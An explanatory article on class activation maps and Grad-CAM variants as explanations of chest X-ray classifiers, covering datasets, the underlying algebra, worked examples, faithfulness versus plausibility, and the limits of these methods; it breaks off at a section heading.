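# Class activation maps as explanations of radiograph classifiers: what they show a human reader

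## Chest radiograph classifiers and the heat maps shown with them

A class activation map is a heat map that marks which parts of an image raised a classifier's score for a category. Computing it from the classifier's weights takes very little extra work, and since 2017 researchers have often printed one next to the output of programs that classify chest X-rays. The figure usually shows the X-ray in grey with a red and yellow patch over the chest, and a label such as "pneumonia" with a probability. Papers often present the patch as an explanation of the label, but whether it is one depends on what the reader wants explained.

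A radiograph is an X-ray image. Air lets most of the rays through, so healthy lungs look dark, while bone, fluid and the heart absorb more and look pale. Structures along the path of a ray overlap in the image, so a rib can hide a tumour. This is one reason radiographs are hard to read. Most examinations include a view from the front, and many add one from the side. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, call chest radiography the most common imaging examination in the world. Clinicians use it to look for heart and lung disease and to check that pacemakers, lines and tubes are in the right place. An emergency or intensive care doctor often reads the image before a radiologist does.

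A finding is an abnormality that the reader names on the image. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. Pneumothorax is air in the same space, which lets the lung collapse. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, atelectasis is a part of the lung that has lost its air, and a nodule is a small round spot that may be cancer. Radiologists describe what they see in free text and usually summarize it under the heading "impression".

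### From image to flag

Nearly all these classifiers are convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network slides small filters over the output of the layer below and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Higher layers have a coarser grid of places and more filters. The last convolutional layer produces the feature map, a coarse grid with many channels, one for each filter. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, built one of the first large chest radiograph classifiers. They fed in images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and got heat maps of 32 by 32 cells. Each cell therefore covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, though its values also depend on the pixels around that block.

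The network pools each channel over the whole grid to get one number per channel; the simplest design takes the average. It multiplies each number by a weight it learned for the finding and adds the products to get the class score, s. A fixed function, the sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability p between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. If the probability passes a threshold, the program flags that finding. Each finding has its own weights and score, so one radiograph can have several flags or none.

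Pooling discards the location of features in the image. A class activation map recovers it by applying the classifier's weights for a class to each cell of the unpooled feature map.

People choose the threshold based on how the classifier will be used. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Because the choice varies, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not require a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen radiograph with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best network of Wang and colleagues reached 0.81 for cardiomegaly, 0.63 for pneumonia and 0.56 for masses.

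A classifier with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false flags. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 1,062 of 108,948 images are labeled pneumonia, just under 1%. Suppose a much better classifier than theirs caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged only 20% of the rest. It would raise about 850 true flags and 21,600 false ones, or 25 false for each true. The ratio would be better in a ward full of people with coughs and fevers, but anyone who works with such a classifier will still see many false flags, and software can draw a heat map for each one.

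### Labels without locations

Researchers train a classifier by running it on many labelled radiographs and adjusting its weights until its outputs agree with the labels. The label nearly always records whether a condition such as pneumothorax is present in the image but not where it is, mostly because marking locations is expensive. Researchers can pay crowd workers to draw boxes around cats and cars in photographs, but crowd workers cannot read radiographs, and Wang and colleagues thought it might be infeasible to get boxes for a whole collection. Hospitals did have a written report for every image, so Wang and colleagues extracted labels from the reports.

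Four public collections come up again and again in this research.

ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, extends the ChestX-ray8 collection that Wang and colleagues first published. It has 112,120 frontal images and labels for 14 findings. To produce the labels, software searched the radiology reports for disease names and used hand-written grammar rules to discard mentions that the radiologist had negated or hedged. Compared with human annotations of a separate set of reports, the software did well overall but found only 40% of the masses. This comparison tested the labels only against reports, so a label that matches its report can still be wrong about the image. A radiologist also drew boxes on 983 images, which the team kept for testing.

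*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of 224,316 chest radiographs of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. A rule-based program marks each of 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain, based on the impression section of the radiology report. Pneumonia is strictly a clinical diagnosis, which an image can only suggest, and it has 15,658 uncertain labels in the training set, compared with 4,576 positive ones. For the test set of 500 examinations, radiologists assigned the labels by looking at the images.

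MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, together with the full reports. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) added labels in a companion release, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. They ran the CheXpert program and another, NegBio, over the reports and published both sets of labels for the same 14 categories.

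Unlike the other collections, *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) has labels and locations that radiologists marked by eye. Seventeen radiologists drew rectangles around 22 kinds of abnormality on 18,000 images from two Vietnamese hospitals. Three radiologists worked independently on each training image, and five settled the labels of each test image. The collection is small compared with the others, probably because drawing rectangles takes so much work.

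Nguyen and colleagues argue that locating an abnormality matters even more to a radiologist than naming it for the image as a whole. They think the lack of locations partly explains why such systems had seen so little clinical use. If a classifier reports only "nodule", the doctor has to search both lungs for whatever triggered the label. Class activation maps, which have become popular, show the doctor where to look, even though the network was trained without boxes marking the abnormalities. They may also help catch a classifier that relies on a shortcut, a feature such as a hospital's marker that predicts the label without being a sign of disease.

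### How the maps became explanations

Wang and colleagues used the heat map to locate disease. They thresholded it at two brightness levels, drew boxes around the remaining regions, and compared these with the radiologist's boxes. They thought the locations might later help a program write reports.

Within months, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) made a stronger claim for class activation maps. It trained a 121-layer network on ChestX-ray14, raised the AUROC for pneumonia to 0.77, and compared the network with four radiologists on 420 images. The network's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught, was 0.435, while the radiologists averaged 0.387. Neither the network nor the radiologists had the patient's history or a side view. This result made CheXNet famous. The maps appear in a section called "Model Interpretation", where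 one caption describes the model as detecting diseased lung in two lobes "to arrive at the pneumonia diagnosis". The maps are computed in much the same way as in ChestX-ray8, but this caption presents the highlighted area as a step in the model's reasoning. The model's output was correct in all six examples in the figure.

Irvin and colleagues illustrated CheXpert in the same way, using Grad-CAM, a variant that works on more kinds of network. One of their examples shows fluid in the lungs that two radiologists had missed. The network gave it a probability of 0.824, and the map covers the affected area.

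Nine years after CheXNet, papers still present heat maps as a reason to trust a classifier. Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, give the usual motive for explaining a model's output: clinicians have to justify their decisions to patients, and they cannot do so if they do not know what the output is based on. Bahram, Omer and Mohammed (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification*, trained seven networks to sort radiographs into five classes and drew Grad-CAM maps for the best one. The maps highlighted the upper lungs for tuberculosis and the edge of the heart for cardiomegaly. They write that these patterns match radiologists' criteria, "boosting trust in the model's decision-making process", but add that they looked at only some sample cases and that no radiologist checked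 the maps systematically. The two classes with nearly perfect AUROC, tuberculosis and COVID-19, were also the two whose images came from different databases than the rest. The network could have used any difference between the databases to identify those classes, including one that appears over the lungs.

*PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applies seven kinds of saliency map, including Grad-CAM, and concludes that the predictions rest on "anatomically relevant areas instead of dataset-specific confounders". But the maps all came from test images that had the finding, so the sample excluded false positives, where a confounder would cause errors. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) is more careful with similar maps. It reports that they highlight the enlarged heart, as one would hope, but treats them only as a source of hypotheses, because the impression they give depends on which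 examples one picks.

### What a reader might want explained

Suppose the program flags a pneumothorax and the map glows over the upper right lung. The doctor could be asking any of four things.

1. Where did the classifier find its evidence? Around the upper right lung, if the map is accurate.
2. What did it take that evidence to be? Several things can lie under the same patch: the thin edge of a collapsed lung, a drain that a surgeon has put in, the border of a rib.
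3. Why does that support the answer? A lung edge with no blood vessels beyond it means that air has got in between the lung and the chest wall. A drain means only that somebody has already treated the patient for something.
4. Is the answer right? Does this patient have a pneumothorax?

A class activation map is designed to show which parts of a radiograph contributed to the classifier's output. The doctor has to infer what the classifier responded to there, and someone who knows what a pneumothorax looks like will do so quickly, perhaps without noticing.

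*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) gives an example in which heat maps did not distinguish correct predictions from false ones. The study drew Grad-CAM maps for pneumothorax predictions on MIMIC-CXR to which a CheXNet-type network had given a probability of at least 0.9. The colour was concentrated on the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 correct predictions and in all eight false ones. These numbers are very small, and the study calls the evidence suggestive. It also infers that the network was matching a fixed spatial template instead of signs of disease. That may well be true, but a heat map alone cannot establish what evidence the network used.

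A heat map can be judged on its faithfulness and its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define both terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and their definitions also apply to image classifiers. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a map that correctly shows a score coming from a hospital's marker in the corner of the radiograph is faithful but looks absurd. If a map highlighted the correct lobe whatever the network computed, it would be plausible but useless as an explanation of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the person relying on it has no reason to doubt it.

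They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that a test of faithfulness cannot use human answers as its standard, because a wrong output needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. This is awkward for radiology because the boxes radiologists draw are human answers. A map that fits a box has passed a test of localization, which on this argument bears on plausibility rather than faithfulness. When a classifier flags a finding that is not there, the map has no correct box to fit, but it may still accurately record what the network did.

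An explanation can be useful without showing what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs shown with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlighted text had affected the output.

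They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so it will always fail in some cases. In practice, it has to be faithful enough for a given model and kind of input. This is still hard to judge because, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can only measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can change from one task or model to the next.

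## How a class activation map is computed from the class score

In one common design, the network ends with an average over the grid and one set of weights per finding. Its class score then splits exactly into one contribution from each cell of the grid, and a class activation map is a picture of those contributions. This algebra guarantees, without a proxy, that the map is faithful to the last step of the computation, but it does not guarantee faithfulness to the earlier steps.

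Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the map in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They wanted to locate objects in ordinary photographs with a network that had learned only from image labels. Popular networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, which mix all the cells together and lose the locations of objects. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers from three well-known networks, replaced them with average pooling and a single linear layer, and trained the networks further. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points, but it made the class score simple enough to split into contributions from each cell.

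### Taking the score apart

Suppose the feature map has H rows and W columns, and let Aₖ(u,v) be the response of channel k in the cell at row u and column v. The network first averages each channel over all HW cells:

mean(Aₖ) = (1/HW) · Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u,v)

It then computes the class score, here written z:

z = b + Σₖ wₖ · mean(Aₖ)

Here wₖ is the finding's weight for channel k. The bias b, which the network also learned for the finding, is the same for every radiograph.

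Both steps only add and multiply by constants, so their order does not matter. One can combine the channels within each cell first and average over the cells afterwards:

z = b + (1/HW) · Σᵤᵥ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v) ]

The part in square brackets is a single number for each cell. Those numbers are the class activation map:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v)

Moving b to the other side and multiplying by HW gives the sum of the whole map:

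Σᵤᵥ M(u,v) = HW · (z − b)

Zhou and colleagues pool by adding instead of averaging and set the bias to 0, so the cells in their map add up to the class score.

Because each finding has its own weights, the same feature map yields a different class activation map for each finding. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below. A radiograph has one map for effusion and another for pneumothorax, so a heat map means little unless the reader knows which finding it belongs to. Rajpurkar and colleagues used the same formula for CheXNet, then enlarged the map to the size of the radiograph and overlaid it.

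### A worked example

This example uses a grid of two rows and two columns with two channels. Channel 1 responds with 12 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. Channel 2 responds with 2 in both bottom cells. The weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5, so channel 2 counts against the finding, and the bias is −1.

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | M = A₁ − 0.5·A₂ | Contribution to the score, M/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
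| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Sum | 12 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |

The network averages each channel before applying the weights. The channel averages are 3 and 1, so z = −1 + 1·3 − 0.5·1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.82. The map sums to 10, which equals HW(z − b) = 4 · (1.5 + 1).

At this level, the map exactly reflects each cell's contribution to the score. If the top left cell had held 0 instead of 12, the score would have been 3 lower, and the probability would have been 0.18.

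### One measurement, shown twice

The network computes the class score and the class activation map from the same feature map with the same weights, and the score determines the map's sum. A bright patch beside a score of 0.82 is therefore not independent evidence for the finding, though a doctor may read it that way. For a given classifier and finding, any two radiographs with the same score have maps with the same sum, even if only one of the patients has the disease.

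Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, state the identity for a chest radiograph classifier and call the map "a spatial rearrangement" of evidence that the score already summarizes. Their network, a DenseNet-121 (the design CheXNet used), turns a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels into a grid of 10 by 10 cells with 1,024 channels. For eight radiographs, they computed the map both directly from the classifier's weights and from gradients of the class score, which is how Grad-CAM gets its channel weights. After scaling, the two versions differed by at most 0.0000153, while the highest value on the maps was 31.25. This check confirms the channel weights, and the sum then follows by algebra. On a grid of 100 cells, a cell with a value of 31.25 adds only 0.31 to the class score.

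The map does show location, which the score does not. In the worked example, if channel 1's response of 12 moves to the bottom right cell, the map becomes 0 and 0 in the top row and −1 and 11 in the bottom row, and the score is still 1.5. If the 12 is instead spread evenly, with 3 in every cell, the map becomes 3, 3, 2 and 2, with no hot spot, and the score is still 1.5. Average pooling gives all three images the same score, although a person could tell them apart by their maps. Chapagai and colleagues went on to test whether the location helps people tell right flags from wrong ones, using radiographs from three sites.

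Because the score depends on the average of the map's cells, a map can have a bright cell even when the score is low. On a grid of 100 cells, raising the score by 2.5 requires adding a total of 250 across the map. An enlarged heart that covers 25 cells would have to add 10 to each, while a nodule that fits in one cell would have to add all 250 to that cell.

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, measured this effect on photographs by applying the classifier's last layer to each cell separately. On one test set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, a ResNet-50, another common convolutional network, identified the right object in 7.2% of the photographs, but in 38.9% at least one cell gave the right answer by itself. This test is lenient, because one correct cell anywhere in the grid is enough, but it suggests that in many of the failures the network had responded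 to the object and that response was then lost in the average.

This calculation depends on the average and the linear layer. If a network kept each channel's largest response instead of the average, the score in the worked example would be −1 + 12 − 1 = 10, and smaller responses elsewhere would have no effect on it. Zhou and colleagues preferred the average partly because it encourages a network to respond to the whole object, whereas with the maximum, a response to the most distinctive part can be enough. The difference in their tests was small. With five guesses per photograph, the localization error was 43.0% with the average and 45.3% with the maximum.

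*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows that in networks with other kinds of final layers, Grad-CAM can highlight areas that have no influence on the output.

### What the formula leaves out

The bias is the easiest omission to see. If b in the worked example changes from −1 to −3, the score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags the finding. The map stays exactly the same, so a reader cannot tell from it alone whether the program flagged the finding.

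Zhou and colleagues dropped the bias because it made little or no difference to classification. Their networks picked the highest of 1,000 scores, whereas a radiograph classifier compares each finding's score with a threshold, and many findings are rare. If a finding is present in 1% of the training images, a network whose output ignored the image would do best by always giving a probability of 1%, which corresponds to a score of about −4.6. The bias is the natural place to store that constant, although how much of it ends up there depends on the training. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave the rare positive images extra weight when training their pneumonia detector, which cancels the effect, but they trained the 14-finding version without such weights. Their printed formula for the map has no bias term in either case.

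Karjauv puts the bias back by adding it to every cell, which turns the example's map into 11, −1, −2 and −2. These values average 1.5, which equals the score. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how networks represent concepts such as "building", also spreads the bias over the cells, because when the bias dominates, a map without it can have the same sign everywhere, and the viewer then learns very little from it.

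The map also doesn't show which channels contributed to a cell's value. Each cell in the network of Chapagai and colleagues holds 1,024 numbers, and the map reduces them to one. The 12 in the example came from a single channel, but a dozen channels contributing 1 each would have produced the same map. Channels can also cancel each other out. If channel 1 responded with 4 in some cell and channel 2 with 8, the map would show 4 − 4 = 0, the same as for a cell where no channel responded.

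In one of CheXNet's published examples, the patient has a collapsed right lung and a chest tube, and the caption credits the model with detecting "the abnormal lung". The map cannot support that wording. Some channels may respond to the edge of a collapsed lung and others to tubes, and the two amounts cannot be recovered once the formula has added them together. Examining the channels separately would help only partly, because they are not labeled. Zhou and colleagues write that they "expect" each channel to respond to some visual pattern, and they cite earlier studies in support, but identifying the pattern requires separate research for every channel.

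Finally, the formula takes the feature map as given. In a DenseNet-121, it describes only the last of 121 layers. It shows that channel 1 had a value of 12 in the top left cell and how much that added to the score, but not how the radiograph's pixels produced the 12. The other 120 layers compute that value, and they contain nearly all of what the network learned.

### Which pixels a cell depends on

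Zhou and colleagues state that their map measures the importance of "the activation at spatial grid (x,y)". In the next paragraph they enlarge the map to the size of the image and read it as showing the important regions of the image. This reading assumes that a grid cell responds to the pixels underneath it, which does not follow from the algebra.

The receptive field of a cell is the part of the input image that can affect its value. It grows with every layer. A cell in the first layer with a filter three pixels wide depends on 3 by 3 pixels. A second such layer widens this to 5 by 5, and a third to 7 by 7. Strides make it grow faster: if the first filter moves two pixels at a time, the same three layers reach 11 by 11. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for the width r, where kₗ is the filter width of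 layer l and sₗ its stride:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Their results range from 195 pixels for AlexNet, an early network, to 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. For DenseNet-121, the formula gives 2,071 pixels. The input radiographs were only 320 pixels wide for Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 and 224 for CheXNet, so in principle every cell of the grid can depend on every pixel of the radiograph, including the letters a technician placed in the corner.

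In practice, the pixels in a cell's receptive field influence it very unevenly. A pixel near the centre can affect the cell along many paths through the layers, and a pixel at the edge along only a few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for simplified networks that the influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. They then measured it in a network trained on street scenes, whose receptive field was 505 pixels wide in theory. The part with noticeable influence was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after. Each cell of that network's output represented a width of 16 pixels, so after training a cell still drew on an area about nine cells wide.

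The maps also succeed at finding objects, which would hardly be possible if cells usually responded to something far away. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region above 20% of the map's maximum. With a slightly different rule for choosing the boxes, their best network had a localization error of 37.1% on the test photographs, compared with 26.7% for a similar network trained on boxes.

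Some cells, however, depend on pixels far from those beneath them. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) changed the pixels of an image in small steps to push the responses in one chosen cell towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. In a ResNet-101 with a grid of 7 by 7 cells, given a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on the ear or the head, and others on much of the body and the background. In two deep face recognition networks, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face, while in a shallower network they depended on pixels close to those beneath them. Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarged maps can mislead. Their figure shows only one photograph and one face, so it proves that such cells exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. It is also compatible with the bell curve of Luo and colleagues, who looked at the cell in the centre of the grid.

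Karjauv's experiments give a rough idea of how often background cells depend on an object elsewhere in the image. In 34.5% of photographs, at least one background cell of the ResNet-50 gave the object's class. When Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to 28.7%, so in a modest share of the images those cells had depended on the object. For EfficientNet, another convolutional network, it fell from 55.3% to 24.6%. It fell even more, from 89.2% to 35.8%, for Swin, a transformer, which is a type of network designed to pass information between distant places in an image. These numbers are approximate because, as Karjauv notes, covering part of a photograph creates an unnatural image.

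All of these measurements come from photographs, but the same thing can happen with radiographs. *Chester* (2019), which describes a chest X-ray classifier that runs in a web browser, gives the tissue next to a nodule as an example of an area that can change how strongly the network responds to the nodule. In that case the bright cell is at most slightly out of place. A marker in the corner of the film is more serious, because it could in principle raise the response of a cell over the lung, and the map's bright patch would then be on the lung.

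## Grad-CAM and later variants for other networks

The formula for a class activation map needs a single weight per channel, which many networks don't have. The older network VGG-16, for example, feeds the whole feature map into three fully connected layers, and Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers before they could draw their maps. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) leaves the network unchanged and takes the channel weights from gradients.

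### From weights to gradients

The gradient of the class score z with respect to one number in the feature map is the rate at which z changes when that number changes slightly. Software computes it by working backwards from the score, as it does during training. Grad-CAM has four steps:

1. Compute z for the finding.
2. Compute the gradient ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v) for every channel k and every cell (u,v).
3. Average each channel's gradients over the grid to get its weight: αₖ = (1/HW) · Σᵤᵥ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v).
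4. Add up the channels with these weights and set negative results to 0: G(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u,v)).

In the earlier example with four cells and two channels, raising one cell of channel 1 by 1 raises both that channel's average and the score by 1/4. The gradient is therefore 0.25 in every cell of channel 1, and −0.125 in every cell of channel 2. Averaging leaves these values unchanged, so they are the weights. The weighted sum is 3 in the top left cell, 0 in the top right and −0.25 in each bottom cell, and the last step sets the negative values to 0, which leaves 3, 0, 0 and 0. The class activation map was 12, 0, −1 and −1, so the Grad-CAM map is its positive part divided by 4. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that the two methods' weights agree up to a constant factor for every network that ends in an average and a linear layer. This factor disappears when software rescales the map for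 display.

Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero, and their values cannot be recovered from the map. The map's sum therefore no longer matches what the cells contributed to the score. In the example, the map sums to 3, while the cells contributed 2.5. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because in a photograph they probably belong to some other object. When they kept them, the localization error on the first guess rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. This argument is weaker for radiographs, where each finding has its own score and evidence against one finding need not be evidence for another. Normal lung markings that reach the chest wall may lower a network's score for pneumothorax, but on a Grad-CAM map those cells look the same as cells with no response. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a companion map, made by reversing the sign of the gradients, that shows the cells which lower the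 score. In the example, this map has 0.25 in each bottom cell and 0 elsewhere.

*XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (Ridwan, 2025) is a typical use of Grad-CAM. Ridwan trained a ResNet-50 to tell pneumonia from normal lungs in children's radiographs and enlarged its 7 by 7 Grad-CAM maps to 224 by 224 pixels. One stated reason for choosing Grad-CAM is that it needs no changes to the network. But a ResNet-50 already ends in an average and a linear layer, so the original CAM formula would also have needed no changes and would have kept the negative cells.

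### Where averaging the gradients goes wrong

The gradient has a separate value for each cell, but Grad-CAM keeps only the average. This loses no information if the network treats all cells alike, as it must with average pooling. A network that feeds the grid directly into a fully connected layer, however, has a separate weight for every channel in every cell, so the same feature can count differently depending on where it appears. For example, gas under the left side of the diaphragm is usually in the stomach, while gas under the right side can mean a perforated bowel, so a network might well learn opposite weights for the same feature in the two places.

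With one channel and two places, the score might be z = 3·A(left) − A(right). If the response A is 1 on the left and 2 on the right, then z = 3 − 2 = 1.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | 3 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 2 |

The averaged gradient is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies the channel by 1 and returns it unchanged. The map peaks on the right, at the place that lowered the score. If the response there dropped to 0, the score would rise from 1 to 3.

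Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed a simple repair. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each response by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

H(u,v) = Σₖ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v) · Aₖ(u,v)

In the example, this gives 3 and −2, which are the true contributions. For display, HiResCAM also sets negative values to 0, which leaves the left cell bright and the right cell blank.

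Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly which cells raised the score if the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the map comes from the last convolutional layer. They give no guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, and they know of no gradient-based method that has one for every network. This is partly because there may be no correct way to divide such a network's score among the cells. Suppose the score is z = max(0, A(left) + A(right) − 3) and both responses are 2. The score is then 1, and removing either response takes it to 0. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM assigns 2 to each cell, a total of 4 for a score of 1.

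For many chest radiograph classifiers, the choice between these methods hardly matters. ResNets and DenseNets, such as CheXNet, end in average pooling and a linear layer. Draelos and Carin show that for such networks, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer, apart from a constant factor and the treatment of negative cells. To compare the methods, they had to build versions of a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 without the average pooling.

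They trained these on photographs of 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for every kind. They then showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from the modified ResNet-34, without saying which method had made each map. For 18 of the 20 kinds of object, workers chose the Grad-CAM map more often than the HiResCAM map as the one more focused on the object. For airplanes, they chose Grad-CAM in 60% of answers and HiResCAM in 14%. Grad-CAM tends to spread the colour over more of the object, which people like. Anyone choosing a method by eye would usually have chosen the less faithful one, which is the mistake Jacovi and Goldberg warn about.

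The error can also make a good classifier look bad. Draelos and Carin applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to a network that reads chest CT scans. (*Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) extends Grad-CAM to these three-dimensional scans by averaging the gradients over depth as well as height and width.) In their two examples, both lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network for a fault it did not have, though two chosen examples cannot show how often this happens.

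### Colour on a part the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the problem with a network that cannot use the bottom of the image. Its design was close to VGG-16, with a final grid of 14 by 14 cells. They fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of the grid to the first fully connected layer, then trained the network on photographs. Cells in the top five rows still draw on some of the pixels below them, but the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows cannot affect the output. The network's top prediction was still correct for 66.5% of photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the block.

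They made 100 images by joining two photographs of the same kind of animal, with one animal in the dead strip, and another 100 with an image generator. A faithful map should leave the strip blank. Their measure divides the size of the map within the strip by the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A uniform map would score 49%. On the joined photographs, Grad-CAM scored 22.7%, so it favoured the part of the image that the network could use but still highlighted an animal that had no influence on the output.

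HiResCAM's result was exactly 0, because a cell with no connection to the score always has a gradient of 0. This holds even though Draelos and Carin's guarantee does not cover this network, which has three fully connected layers. However, HiResCAM's maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, when only the lowest 24% had no effect on the score. The pixels in between affected the score through cells higher up the grid. This is the receptive field problem again, in which a map that is correct for the cells becomes wrong for the pixels when it is enlarged.

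A radiograph classifier built on VGG-16 can fail Taimeskhanov and colleagues' test in this way, but a DenseNet-121 with average pooling cannot, because the average weights every cell equally.

### Other ways to weight the channels

Researchers have proposed many further variants. Three of them are common in papers on medical images.

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) computes each channel's weight as a weighted average of the positive gradients only, instead of a plain average of all gradients. It is designed to mark every instance when an image contains several of the same object, such as several nodules on a radiograph.

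*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights channels by their effect on the class score instead of by gradients. It enlarges each channel to the size of the image, uses it as a mask that dims the areas where the channel is less active, and runs the network again on the masked image. Channels whose masked images get a high class score receive a large weight. This needs one extra run per channel, or 1,024 for a DenseNet-121.

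Eigen-CAM displays the first principal component of the feature map, the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in it. It uses neither gradients nor the class score, so it produces the same map of a radiograph for every finding. This map may show where the network responds strongly, but it cannot explain why the program flagged an effusion and not a pneumothorax.

Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM still give each channel one weight for the whole grid. The example with two places has only one channel, so any positive weight produces a map with values in the ratio 1 to 2 and its peak on the wrong side. In the test with the dead strip, Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured 28.8% for Grad-CAM++, 19.9% for Score-CAM and 51.7% for Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM's result is slightly worse than that of an even map.

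### Transformers have no feature map

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a token, which is a list of numbers. ViT-B/16, a common model, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, which gives 196 tokens. It adds a class token that doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The tokens then pass through 12 blocks, each with an attention step that updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the others. In the standard design, only the class token goes to the final classifier.

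To apply Grad-CAM, researchers remove the class token, put the other 196 tokens back into their grid, and treat each position in each token's list of numbers as a channel. They then use the formula as before. The result may not mean the same thing, because after several attention steps the token from one patch contains information from the whole image.

After the final attention step, patch tokens can no longer affect the class token, so their gradients are all 0 and a map that averages those gradients is blank. The map has to use an earlier layer, and papers differ on which one. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, use the normalization layer at the start of the last block and call this the standard recipe. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), whose images include chest radiographs,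 uses a different normalization layer in the last block and calls that common practice.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places in each block that could supply the "feature map" and two sets of gradients that could supply the weights. With 12 blocks, that already makes 144 maps for one image and one class. When they drew the maps for a photograph of a terrier, some marked the dog, others marked its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from the middle blocks often looked more convincing than those from the last, so a researcher who tries a few settings and publishes the most convincing map can make the network look more sensible than it is.

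Readers usually cannot check for this. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers, Wall and colleagues found only 26 that justified their adaptation or cited work that did. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The audit covers computer vision venues and one general engineering journal, so the share in radiology may differ, but a radiograph paper that reports only "Grad-CAM on a ViT" also leaves its adaptation unjustified.

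### Attention-based maps and the pneumothorax study

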